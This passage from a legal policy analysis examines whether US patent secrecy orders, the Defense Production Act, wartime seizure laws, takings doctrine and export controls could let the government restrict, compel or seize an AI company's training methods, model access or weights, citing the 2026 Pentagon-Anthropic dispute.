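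*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, matches inventions that had been under secrecy orders issued under the 1951 Act with similar inventions that had not. It measures follow-on work by counting citations in later patents and comparing the patents' texts. Inventions that had been secret for five years received about 45 percent fewer citations on average, and they did not catch up after the government released them. Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. The government chooses inventions because they look militarily useful, and civilian inventors might have cited some of them less even without an order.

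Both studies suggest that secrecy orders can delay the spread of an idea, and that this hurts American inventors as well as foreign ones. It is less certain that the findings apply to AI, where researchers learn more from papers, published code and former colleagues than from patents.

### Are orders on private inventors constitutional?

Nestor argues that the Act is constitutionally doubtful when the government applies it to private inventors. A secrecy order is a prior restraint that an agency can impose without going to court, and here it covers information that did not come from the government. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to block publication even of the government's own classified documents, so Nestor asks how an agency could justify silencing a private person about their own idea.

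Nestor adds that inventors can hardly get a court to rule on a challenge to an order. While an order is in force, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a lawsuit. Once the government lifts the order, a court may hold that the injury is over, as happened to the Damnjanovics. She considers this a possible denial of due process. She proposes better ways for judges to hear cases in secret and a rule preserving an inventor's right to challenge an order after it ends.

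Nestor also cites *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), which is weaker evidence. Farag asked the government to put a secrecy order on his own process for enriching uranium, and sued when it refused. The court held that he lacked standing because the threat of nuclear annihilation from his application was "too remote and generalized." Nestor reads this as casting doubt on secrecy orders generally, but the court was deciding whether Farag could sue, not whether an agency may act on a risk it has identified.

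The government's best reply is that nobody has to apply for a patent. Inventors who apply are asking the government for a legal monopoly, and Congress may attach conditions, including a security review and compensation for any loss. They can publish their work instead. The director of the National Security Agency made this point in 1979, saying that if an inventor had chosen academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Nestor accepts that the Act as a whole may be valid, because some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify a restraint. Her stronger claim is that particular orders may be unconstitutional.

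The reply is more convincing when the applicant is a large company than when it is an individual. A company with patent lawyers knows the risk when it files, even if it cannot see the sensitivity list. Somebody who files alone may never have heard of secrecy orders. But for both, the choice ends once an order arrives. The order applies to the invention itself, so withdrawing the application would not clearly restore the inventor's freedom to publish. Compensation does little to justify this loss, because few inventors can obtain it.

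### Why an AI company can usually avoid the Act

Nestor also calls the Act partly obsolete, because an inventor can publish first and apply for a patent later. The invention may therefore already be public when an examiner sees the application. The America Invents Act, whose main changes took effect in 2013, lets inventors apply up to a year after their own disclosure. It also encourages early disclosure, because a rival's later publication of the same idea then does not count against the inventor.

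The 2013 changes probably matter less than she suggests. The older law already let inventors file up to a year after publication, and the new one mainly extended that allowance to sales and public use abroad. Many other countries give inventors little or no time to file after publishing, so a company that wants foreign patents still has good reason to file before it publishes.

A simpler way for AI developers to avoid the Act is not to apply for a patent. They can keep a training method as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This suits a method used only inside the company's own data centres, where customers cannot inspect it. A patent would require the company to explain the method to its competitors, and the company might then struggle to prove that a competitor was using it.

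The Act therefore applies mainly to inventors who already planned to disclose their work through a patent. It gives the government no power over a company that keeps its method secret but guards it poorly against foreign spies, or over a researcher who posts the method online without applying for a patent.

### The example company under the Act

Because the example company has not filed a patent application, the Act does not prevent it from publishing the training method, releasing the weights or selling access to the model.

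If the company did apply for a patent on the method, the government would have no property interest in the invention, and a secrecy order would require a defence agency to conclude that disclosure would harm national security. The agency could point to the model's ability to exploit software flaws and argue that publishing the method would help other countries build similar models. A court might not review the order, and if it did, it would probably defer to the agency's judgment.

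The order would disrupt the company without shutting it down. The researchers who already knew the method, including the foreign nationals, could keep using it, but the company would need permission to explain it to a new engineer or an outside supplier. It could probably still sell access to the model, since customers see the model's answers but not how the company trained it.

The order might not stop the company from releasing the weights either. An application for a training method need not include the weights, and publishing them would violate the order only if doing so disclosed the method. An agency could argue that experts might work out the method from the weights, but it would have to show that they could.

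## Can the Defense Production Act force an AI company to supply its model?

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work, so an agency could probably make an AI company serve it before other customers. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act also lets the government use a model without the company's usual limits. The text gives weaker support for demanding that the company retrain the model or hand over its weights. The Act is about supply and gives officials no general power to keep research secret. Most of its powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them.

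The Act had seven titles when Congress passed it in September 1950. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the one that gave the government power to requisition property. Titles I, III and VII remain.

### What the three titles allow

Title I of the Act contains the power to compel supply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, identifies two powers in its main section. Under the first, the government can require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services. Under the second, the president can require companies to accept such contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary.

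The government has much less experience with allocation. It rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies and vaccines during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, documented that officials barely used the allocation power between those two periods. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far it extends.

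Before officials control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In AI, computing power seems the most natural thing to allocate because it is scarce, whereas anyone holding a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Officials might try to keep a model from the public by reserving the whole service for defence, but that would be using a rationing power to impose a ban. The scarcity finding would also be hard to defend if the company could serve everyone by renting more computers.

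Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and grants, most of which the Defense Department administers (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of this funding for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The government could try to finance AI infrastructure in the same way. A company can turn the money down, so Title III gives officials control only through conditions that the company accepts.

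Title VII defines the Act's terms. It also lets the government make voluntary agreements with industry and require businesses to provide information. It protects companies from liability when they obey an order under the Act. The title also covers the review of certain corporate transactions, which the government runs as a separate system.

The Act defines national defence to include much more than weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* records that Congress has broadened the definition over the years, and one administration used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula. In October 2026 President Trump determined that energy production shortfalls put national defence at risk and invoked the Act to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). An AI company would have little chance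 of persuading a court that a model able to break into computer networks is unrelated to defence.

### How a rated order works

A rated order is a government order that carries a priority rating and a delivery date. If the supplier cannot fill all its orders on time, it must fill the rated order before any unrated or lower-rated work. Customers whose orders are delayed as a result cannot recover damages, because the Act's liability shield covers any act or failure to act that results from compliance. Rated orders are ordinary business for defence suppliers. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm alert, reports that federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

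The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse a rated order on certain grounds, and Rozenshtein picks out two that matter for AI:

- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

Both grounds for refusing an order are defaults that the Commerce Department can override by directing the supplier to accept. But the department has only the powers the Act gives it, so a company could still argue in court that Congress never authorised the demand.

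A company that refuses without a valid ground risks criminal penalties under the Act. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI systems, expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts sometimes grant one within days.

### The reports that Biden required

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the information-gathering power in Title VII to require companies to report on their training activities, model weights and safety tests. It did not require them to supply a model or delay a release.

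Republicans still called the requirements "overreach". The requirements ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. A later president could impose similar ones as long as the Act's power to collect information remains in force.

Rozenshtein thinks this history both hurts and helps an AI company. It is now harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But a duty to report is a much smaller burden than a duty to supply, and the government would need Title I to compel supply.

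### The threat against Anthropic

The dispute began over contract language. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. The Pentagon had originally agreed to limits in Anthropic's existing contract on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to warrantless mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, but the company had few other objections to military work. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of the model that Anthropic had tuned for national security customers. An addendum for government customers allowed uses that Anthropic forbade to civilians, such as analysing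 lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Amodei had also praised partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

Hegseth made his threat on 24 February and gave Amodei until 5:01 pm Eastern time that Friday, 27 February. Besides threatening to invoke the Act, officials warned that Anthropic could lose its contract or that the government could designate it a supply-chain risk, Grantham-Philips reported for the Associated Press in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

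Amodei refused. According to Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the two disputed uses would be unlawful, yet the two sides could not reach an agreement. That suggests they disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military may do with the model. Lee and colleagues give the Pentagon's side some weight, because the armed forces normally answer to Congress, the courts and the chain of command for the legality of their conduct, and a supplier's contract is an odd place to settle questions of legality.

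Members of Congress objected while the threat was still pending. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Act was not meant as a tool "to extort American companies", and she and Senator Andy Kim warned in a joint statement that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Lawfare reports that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded a company whose technology he had just treated as essential. The administration never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so the courts had no order under it to review.

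The threat could have worked without an order. Baker has observed that simply having a power can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time of the ultimatum, though not necessarily because they feared the Act.

### Faster access to an existing service

If the government wants only to be served ahead of other customers for a service that the company already sells, the wording of the priority power fits the demand almost exactly. The company could not claim that it does not perform the service, and if the agency paid the usual price and accepted the usual terms, neither of the two grounds for refusal would apply.

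The Act authorises the president to require "acceptance and performance" of defence contracts by anyone capable of performing them, as well as to give those contracts priority. The best argument for a company that has never sold to the government would be that priority only reorders contracts it has already chosen to make. But a court would have little reason to read "acceptance" narrowly if the government ordered an existing service on ordinary terms.

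### The same service without usage terms

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth most likely had this demand in mind. The government would argue that Claude without contractual restrictions is the same product, because only the contract changes and the weights and capabilities stay the same. The government could also rely on the allocation power, since the words "upon such conditions" seem to let the president set the terms on which a company provides a service.

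Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted service, so the government is asking for something new. The company could also cite the regulation that protects its regularly established terms of sale.

It is debatable whether that regulation covers usage restrictions. The government could argue that "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price, credit and delivery, but not rules about how a buyer uses the product. A software company would reply that it sells permission to use its software in certain ways, so the permitted uses are the central term of the sale.

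The parties could also dispute whether Anthropic's terms were "regularly established". The government could cite the special addendum as evidence that the company adjusted its terms for different customers. Anthropic could reply that it had kept these two limits since it entered the defence market, even while relaxing others.

An allocation order might avoid the regulation on rated orders, but the government would then depend on a power with little history. A court might also question whether the demand concerns allocation at all, since allocating normally means dividing a limited supply among people who want it. The Pentagon already had access to Claude. It objected to the rules for using it and did not suggest that civilian customers were taking too large a share.

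Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language somewhat favours the government. Bullock thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". The text favours the government if a court reads "conditions" in isolation, but the company has a reasonable case if the court considers what the conditions are attached to.

Even if the government won, it might not get what it wanted, because developers also train limits into the model itself. A model may refuse a request that the contract allows, and the government would then have to ask the company to change the model.

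### A retrained model

An order to remove trained-in safeguards would test whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already make. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can, but he disagrees because he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly.

The government's best textual argument comes from the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model could be such development. In Anthropic's case, the government could add that the company already tunes models for national security customers, as it did with Claude Gov, so the order would be for more of a service it already performs.

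The company would rely on the regulation that lets a supplier refuse an order for a service it does not perform. Tuning a model for intelligence analysts is different from removing safeguards that the developer considers essential. Lee and colleagues argue that these safeguards shape how the whole model reasons and responds, so removing them produces a fundamentally different system whose behaviour is hard to predict. The major questions doctrine would also help the company, because it requires clear words from Congress before courts read a statute to grant a power of vast significance.

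The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, saying the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and does not require companies to produce anything. The Defense Production Act expressly authorises the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger case than the FBI did. Even so, a judge might hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its product.

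A company could also object that the order compels speech. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, forcing it to remove limits on weapons and surveillance makes the developer express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government could answer that a model used inside a military network communicates nothing to the public on the company's behalf. That answer is fairly strong for software that plans a supply route, but weaker for a model that converses with its users and explains its refusals.

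Taken together, these objections make forced retraining much harder to defend than a change of contract terms.

### The weights

A demand for the weights would give the government a copy it could run without the company. The government could argue that it is not asking for a new product, because the weights already exist and the model would not need to be changed. It could argue that the weights are among the "materials" that the president may allocate. It could also say that the Act lets it buy what it needs for national defence, and that a military agency may need to run the model on its own secure computers.

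The company could reply that it sells a model's answers and has never sold the model itself, so the weights are "an item not supplied" under the regulation. This argument would be weaker for a developer that already licenses copies to other businesses, and it would fail for one that sells copies to any buyer.

The company could also argue that an order for the model's weights resembles requisition of its most valuable property, a power that Congress let expire from the Act in 1953. A customer who buys a service receives it for a time, but a government with a copy of the weights could keep using the model after the contract ended, retrain it as it liked and ignore every restriction. A court could reasonably infer that the power to place orders does not include the power to requisition. The government would answer that it is placing a paid order for a copy and that the company keeps the original.

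An agency might instead ask the company to install and run the model on government computers, with the company keeping control of the weights. That would look more like a service, particularly if the company already did the same for private customers. If it did not, the company could still object that the agency was ordering a service the company does not perform.

### The Act's expiry date

The Act has always needed renewal, and Congress has extended parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. Recent extensions have been short. Most of the powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 and returned that November. Congress then extended them to January 2026, and later to 30 September 2026.

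Section 2004 of a temporary spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date again, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Congress had not agreed on a replacement by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the most likely outcome was another temporary spending law, perhaps lasting into February or March. Such a law would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included a clause extending it, as it did in September.

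If the powers lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. Haynes Boone explains that existing rated contracts continue, and that agencies can arguably place new orders under some of them. The liability shield has no expiry date. A president could not use a lapsed Act to bring back Biden's reporting duties, because the information power would also have expired. For an AI company with no rated contract, a lapse would remove the immediate risk of compulsion until Congress acted.

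### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate had no companion bill as of August.

For AI companies, the most important change is to Title I. At present the president can use the priority power whenever it seems necessary or appropriate for national defence. The bill would also require one of three things:

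- a national emergency declared by the president;
- a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law;
- a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

Hegseth's demand in February arose from a disagreement over contract terms. Under the bill, officials would have had to tie an order to a declared emergency. This would limit routine use of the power, but only modestly limit its use in a serious confrontation, because the president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The bill's main effect might be to make the president give a public reason that a court could compare with the order.

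The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a June amendment with similar wording. It would also limit officials' control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

H.R. 7688 would also increase the money available under Title III by raising the amount of uncommitted money its fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. The bill would set rules for equity investments too, which bears on Senator Reed's question about the legal basis for the Defense Department's stakes in companies.

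### The example company under the Act

While Title I is in force, an agency could place a rated order for access to the example company's model. The company already sells that access over the internet, so it would probably have to accept the order and serve the agency first. Never having had a government contract would not exempt it. If other customers' requests slowed as a result, the liability shield would protect the company from their claims.

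If an intelligence agency wants to use the model to attack computer systems, which the company's standard terms forbid, the company would have a somewhat better argument than Anthropic had. It has never written special terms for a government customer, so if it applies the rule to every customer, it could more easily call the rule a regularly established term of sale. The Commerce Department could still direct the company to accept the order, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act allows the government to override the rule.

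If the agency wanted a version that no longer refused requests to attack networks, the company could say that it does not retrain models for customers. The government could not cite a product like Claude Gov in response, because the company has none. The company could make a similar argument about the weights, which it has never supplied to anyone.

While the information power is in force, a president could require the company to report on how it trains its models, as Biden did, and a sufficiently detailed request might force it to reveal the training method. The company would probably contest a request that went far beyond test results and general descriptions. Even if it lost, its researchers could publish the method, because the duty to inform the government would not prevent them from telling others.

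## Could the government seize a model or a company outright?

No statute lets the president take over an AI company simply because its model matters to national security. Some older laws let the government take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order, or requisition factories in wartime, but they may not extend to model weights. Congress could pass a broader law. The Constitution would allow the government to seize property under that law but require it to pay for what it took.

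### The steel seizure case

During the Korean War, the American steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as "operating managers for the United States". Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.

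The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion (FindLaw, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 2024) that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes. Black did not accept that the commander in chief could take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production, and wrote that this was a job for lawmakers.

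Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on independent constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may have authority too.
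- The action conflicts with what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided. The president can then rely only on the powers of the office, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

The Supreme Court treated these categories as the accepted framework in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008).

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already set procedures for seizing plants that refused government orders, condemning facilities the government needed, and protecting the general economy, but Truman had used none of them.

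A president who seized an AI company without a statute would face much the same objection. Government lawyers would argue that the seizure belonged in the second category because Congress had not considered software when it wrote the seizure laws, and so had left the question open. The company would reply that Congress had set conditions for seizing private businesses and had let a broader requisition power expire. The company has the better argument, although letting a power expire is weaker evidence of what Congress wanted than voting down a proposal, as Congress did in 1947.

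Jackson would have given the president the widest latitude in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, but not when that power "is turned inward" on a domestic economic dispute. If foreign spies were copying weights from a company's servers, the government could describe a brief military intervention as defence against an attack. It would find it harder to justify keeping the model afterwards. Jackson thought military need alone did not entitle the armed forces to seize property without support in law.

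The seizure of a model would be harder to reverse than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he returned after losing in the Supreme Court. An agency could copy a model's weights in hours, and a judge who later ordered it to delete them could not easily check that it had deleted every copy. An AI company would therefore want a restraining order before officials reached its servers.

### The seizure laws that remain

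The requisition title of the Defense Production Act, which Congress let expire in 1953, would have been the natural law to use. Congress had put a time limit on an earlier power of this kind too. Under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 274* (1941), the president could requisition military equipment, supplies or munitions, but only until 30 June 1943. Apart from the emergency power to block foreign-owned property, the main seizure laws still in force are these:

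| Law | When the president can use it | What the government can take | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | Fair and just rental |
| Industrial mobilisation law (Title 10) | War is under way or imminent, and a company refuses an order | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies | Fair and just rental |
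| Naval procurement law of 1917 | "In time of war", even without an order or a refusal | Any factory, or part of one | Just compensation set by the president; a dissatisfied owner receives half and can sue for more |

Only the Selective Service Act can be used without a war or threat of war. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section, the president must first determine that prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security. Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. The government can then place an order with any company able to produce them. For an order above $25 million, it must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The Act lets either house veto such an order, but the Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional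 in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

If the company refuses the order or fails to deliver, the president can take immediate possession of its plant. A company officer who wilfully refuses faces up to three years in prison. A 1991 executive order, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, delegates the power to place most of these orders to the commerce secretary but leaves the decision to seize with the president.

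The word "articles" is the main obstacle to using this Act to obtain weights. The Act does not mention services, so the government probably could not use it to compel a company to provide access over the internet. The government could order a copy of the weights on a drive and argue that the drive and its contents are an article. The company could cite *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and excluded files sent electronically. That decision helps the company, although the court was reading a different law and a drive is a physical object.

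A data centre fits the Act better because it is easier to describe as a "plant, mine, or other facility". Officials who took one over would probably find the weights on its machines, and they could argue that running the plant includes running its software. But the Act allows them to operate the plant only to produce what the government needs, and it treats the payment as rent, so they would struggle to justify keeping a copy of the weights after returning the building. Many AI developers also rent their computers from cloud companies, and a developer's refusal would not entitle the government to seize a cloud company's data centre.

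The wartime laws have broader wording in places. The 1917 law defines "factory" to include a building used for "any process", which might cover a data centre if a court ignored the surrounding references to workshops and shipyards. However, Congress has not declared war since 1942, and a company would contest whether an undeclared conflict counts. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section also applies when war is "imminent", a term it does not define. The Institute for Law & AI's survey also lists an emergency power in the Communications Act of 1934, but describes it as one of the less promising options for overseeing AI.

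None of the laws in the table compels ordinary employees to work for the government. The Selective Service Act keeps health, safety and employment laws in force at a seized plant, and the employees can resign.

### Using patents and copyrights without permission

The government can use some intellectual property without seizing anything. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* section, a patent owner cannot stop the government, or a contractor working with its authorisation, from using the invention. The owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Engelberg Center, a New York University institute, has proposed using this power to relieve drug shortages such as the 2020 shortage of remdesivir. Similar rules apply to copyrights and to certain protected chip designs.

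The law requires the government to pay for using what it already has. It does not require owners to hand anything over, and it gives the government no power over data centres or staff. An agency could use a training method described in a published patent, but it could not use this law to obtain a method that a company had kept secret, because the law does not mention trade secrets. Copyright probably covers code that a company's engineers wrote, but whether it covers weights is doubtful, because a computer calculates them and American copyright law requires a human author.

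### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If Congress has authorised a taking, the owner can usually demand payment but cannot stop it. *Youngstown* was different because Truman had no authority to seize the mills. His lawyers argued that the companies could sue for money later, but the Court upheld an order ending the seizure.

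The Takings Clause protects trade secrets as well as land and machines. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (Blackmun 1984) concerned test data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The company had spent more than $23.6 million developing the data, and the agency wanted to disclose some of it and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the clause if state law treats them as property. An owner who loses the right to exclude others has lost that property, even if the information is still useful.

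The law promised confidentiality for data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the Court held that breaking that promise could be a taking. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit the data in return for registration. An AI company that shares a model with the government would therefore have a stronger claim if it first got an express promise of secrecy.

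In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the argument that a company consents to give up property without payment by choosing to do business. A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Court held that this was a taking of personal property, and that growers had not given up their right to payment by choosing to sell raisins. On that reasoning, the government could not easily demand free copies of model weights as a condition of selling AI.

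It is less clear that secretly copying weights is a taking at all. The company would keep the original, and Blackmun had written that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If the government never shared its copy, that advantage might survive. The company would argue that the government had taken something it would normally have to license. That argument would be much stronger if the government gave the weights to a competitor.

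The closest precedent for the temporary takeover of a whole business is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and ran it for soldiers until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees and one of the owners as manager, but the company had to stop serving its own customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year plus $45,776.03 for damage to the plant. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government must also pay for any market value in the company's customer relationships during the takeover, because the owners could only wait for the laundry to be returned.

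The Court measured compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the government gains, and counted only value that a buyer would pay for. Suppose, for example, that an AI company is worth $100 billion and expects its current model to earn another $6 billion in profit.

- The Army copies the weights and runs them only on its own computers. It would otherwise have paid $500 million for a licence, so if a court finds a taking, compensation is about $500 million.
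- The government gives the weights to competitors, and the company's expected profit from the model falls from $6 billion to $1 billion. Compensation is about $5 billion.
- The government takes the whole company permanently. Compensation is about $100 billion, because the owners also lose the data centres, the customers and the profits from later models.

Copying the weights for the Army's own use costs 0.5% as much as taking the company. None of these amounts would rise if the model helped the Army prevent $50 billion of damage. A government that wanted only the current model would have a strong financial reason to leave the company privately owned.

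### Can the government requisition know-how?

A seized AI company might not stay valuable for long. In *Kimball Laundry*, the Court observed that good management gives a business some momentum under new owners, but that the momentum runs out unless they apply their own energy and skill.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier AI developer to argue that government control could drive away the researchers an AI company depends on. A handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. Many of the most important are already rich enough to leave, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. In the essay's scenario, the government forces a company to retrain its model. Work slows, senior staff resign, investors and customers lose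 confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

That story is a thought experiment, and the Army did keep most of the laundry's staff. But running a laundry is routine, whereas a leading AI developer has to keep discovering better methods. Losing staff would hardly affect an agency that wanted to keep one dangerous model off the market, but it could ruin a plan to build the next model. Researchers who left might also take the training method to a competitor, which would defeat an attempt to keep the method secret.

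A Cairo Review essay argues that the government may not need to own a company to control it. In its forecast, officials would begin with reporting and testing, then set conditions on access and releases, and later move some development into classified programmes. The companies would resemble defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and duties to the government in a crisis. Nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The essay cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and treats this as contingency planning.

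Controlling a company without owning it avoids the cost of buying it and most of the legal difficulty of seizing it. But in jhallard's scenario, researchers object to what the government makes the company do and start leaving while it is still private, so avoiding a takeover would not fully solve the problem. This kind of control would probably work better for testing models or delaying releases than for forcing researchers to build something they oppose.

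### The example company and seizure

In peacetime, the Selective Service Act would be the government's best statutory means of obtaining the example company's weights. The defence secretary would have to determine that prompt delivery of a copy for the exclusive use of the armed forces was in the interest of national security. Officials would also have to show that Congress had authorised the purchase. The company has never had a government contract, but the Act does not require one. The company could refuse and argue that weights are not "articles or materials" under the Act.

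If the president then seized a data centre the company owned, the company would ask a court to end the seizure, as the steel companies did. If the court refused, the company could still claim rent and the value of the customer business it lost during the takeover. If the government kept a copy of the weights after returning the data centre, the company could also claim for the loss of a trade secret.

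The training method would be harder to obtain. The company has not patented it, so the law on government use of patents does not apply. Officials might find notes and code in a seized building, but the researchers could resign rather than explain them. None of these seizure laws would stop the company from publishing the method or the weights before an order arrived. If it did, it would lose the trade secret and therefore most of its claim to compensation.

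## Can export controls restrict model weights, or access to a running model?

Export controls let the government decide who may receive a technology while leaving it in private hands. They probably allow the government to stop a company from sending model weights abroad or giving them to foreign employees. It is doubtful that they also apply to a foreigner who only sends questions to a model running on the company's computers. The government nevertheless used them that way in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two most capable models. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

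### How export controls work

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It gives the executive branch power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department separately controls weapons and military technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

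Items include software and "technology" as well as physical goods. The regulations define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item, so even an emailed drawing may need a licence. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Companies can usually send items that are not on BIS's control list of sensitive items to most countries without a licence, but further rules restrict sending any item to certain recipients, such as Chinese military intelligence.

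The deemed-export rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but most people on work visas are. A release happens when someone's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.

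The regulations do not cover published information. Information counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website.

BIS normally announces new controls in a public rule. It can also send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government does not publish the letters, and a broader public rule often follows.

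The penalties give companies a strong reason to obey a restriction before challenging it. A person who wilfully violates the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel in Just Security, explains that civil liability is strict, so a company can be liable for a violation it did not intend. If BIS treated service to each of 10,000 foreign customers as a separate violation, the maximum civil penalty would exceed $3 billion.

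### The AI Diffusion Rule

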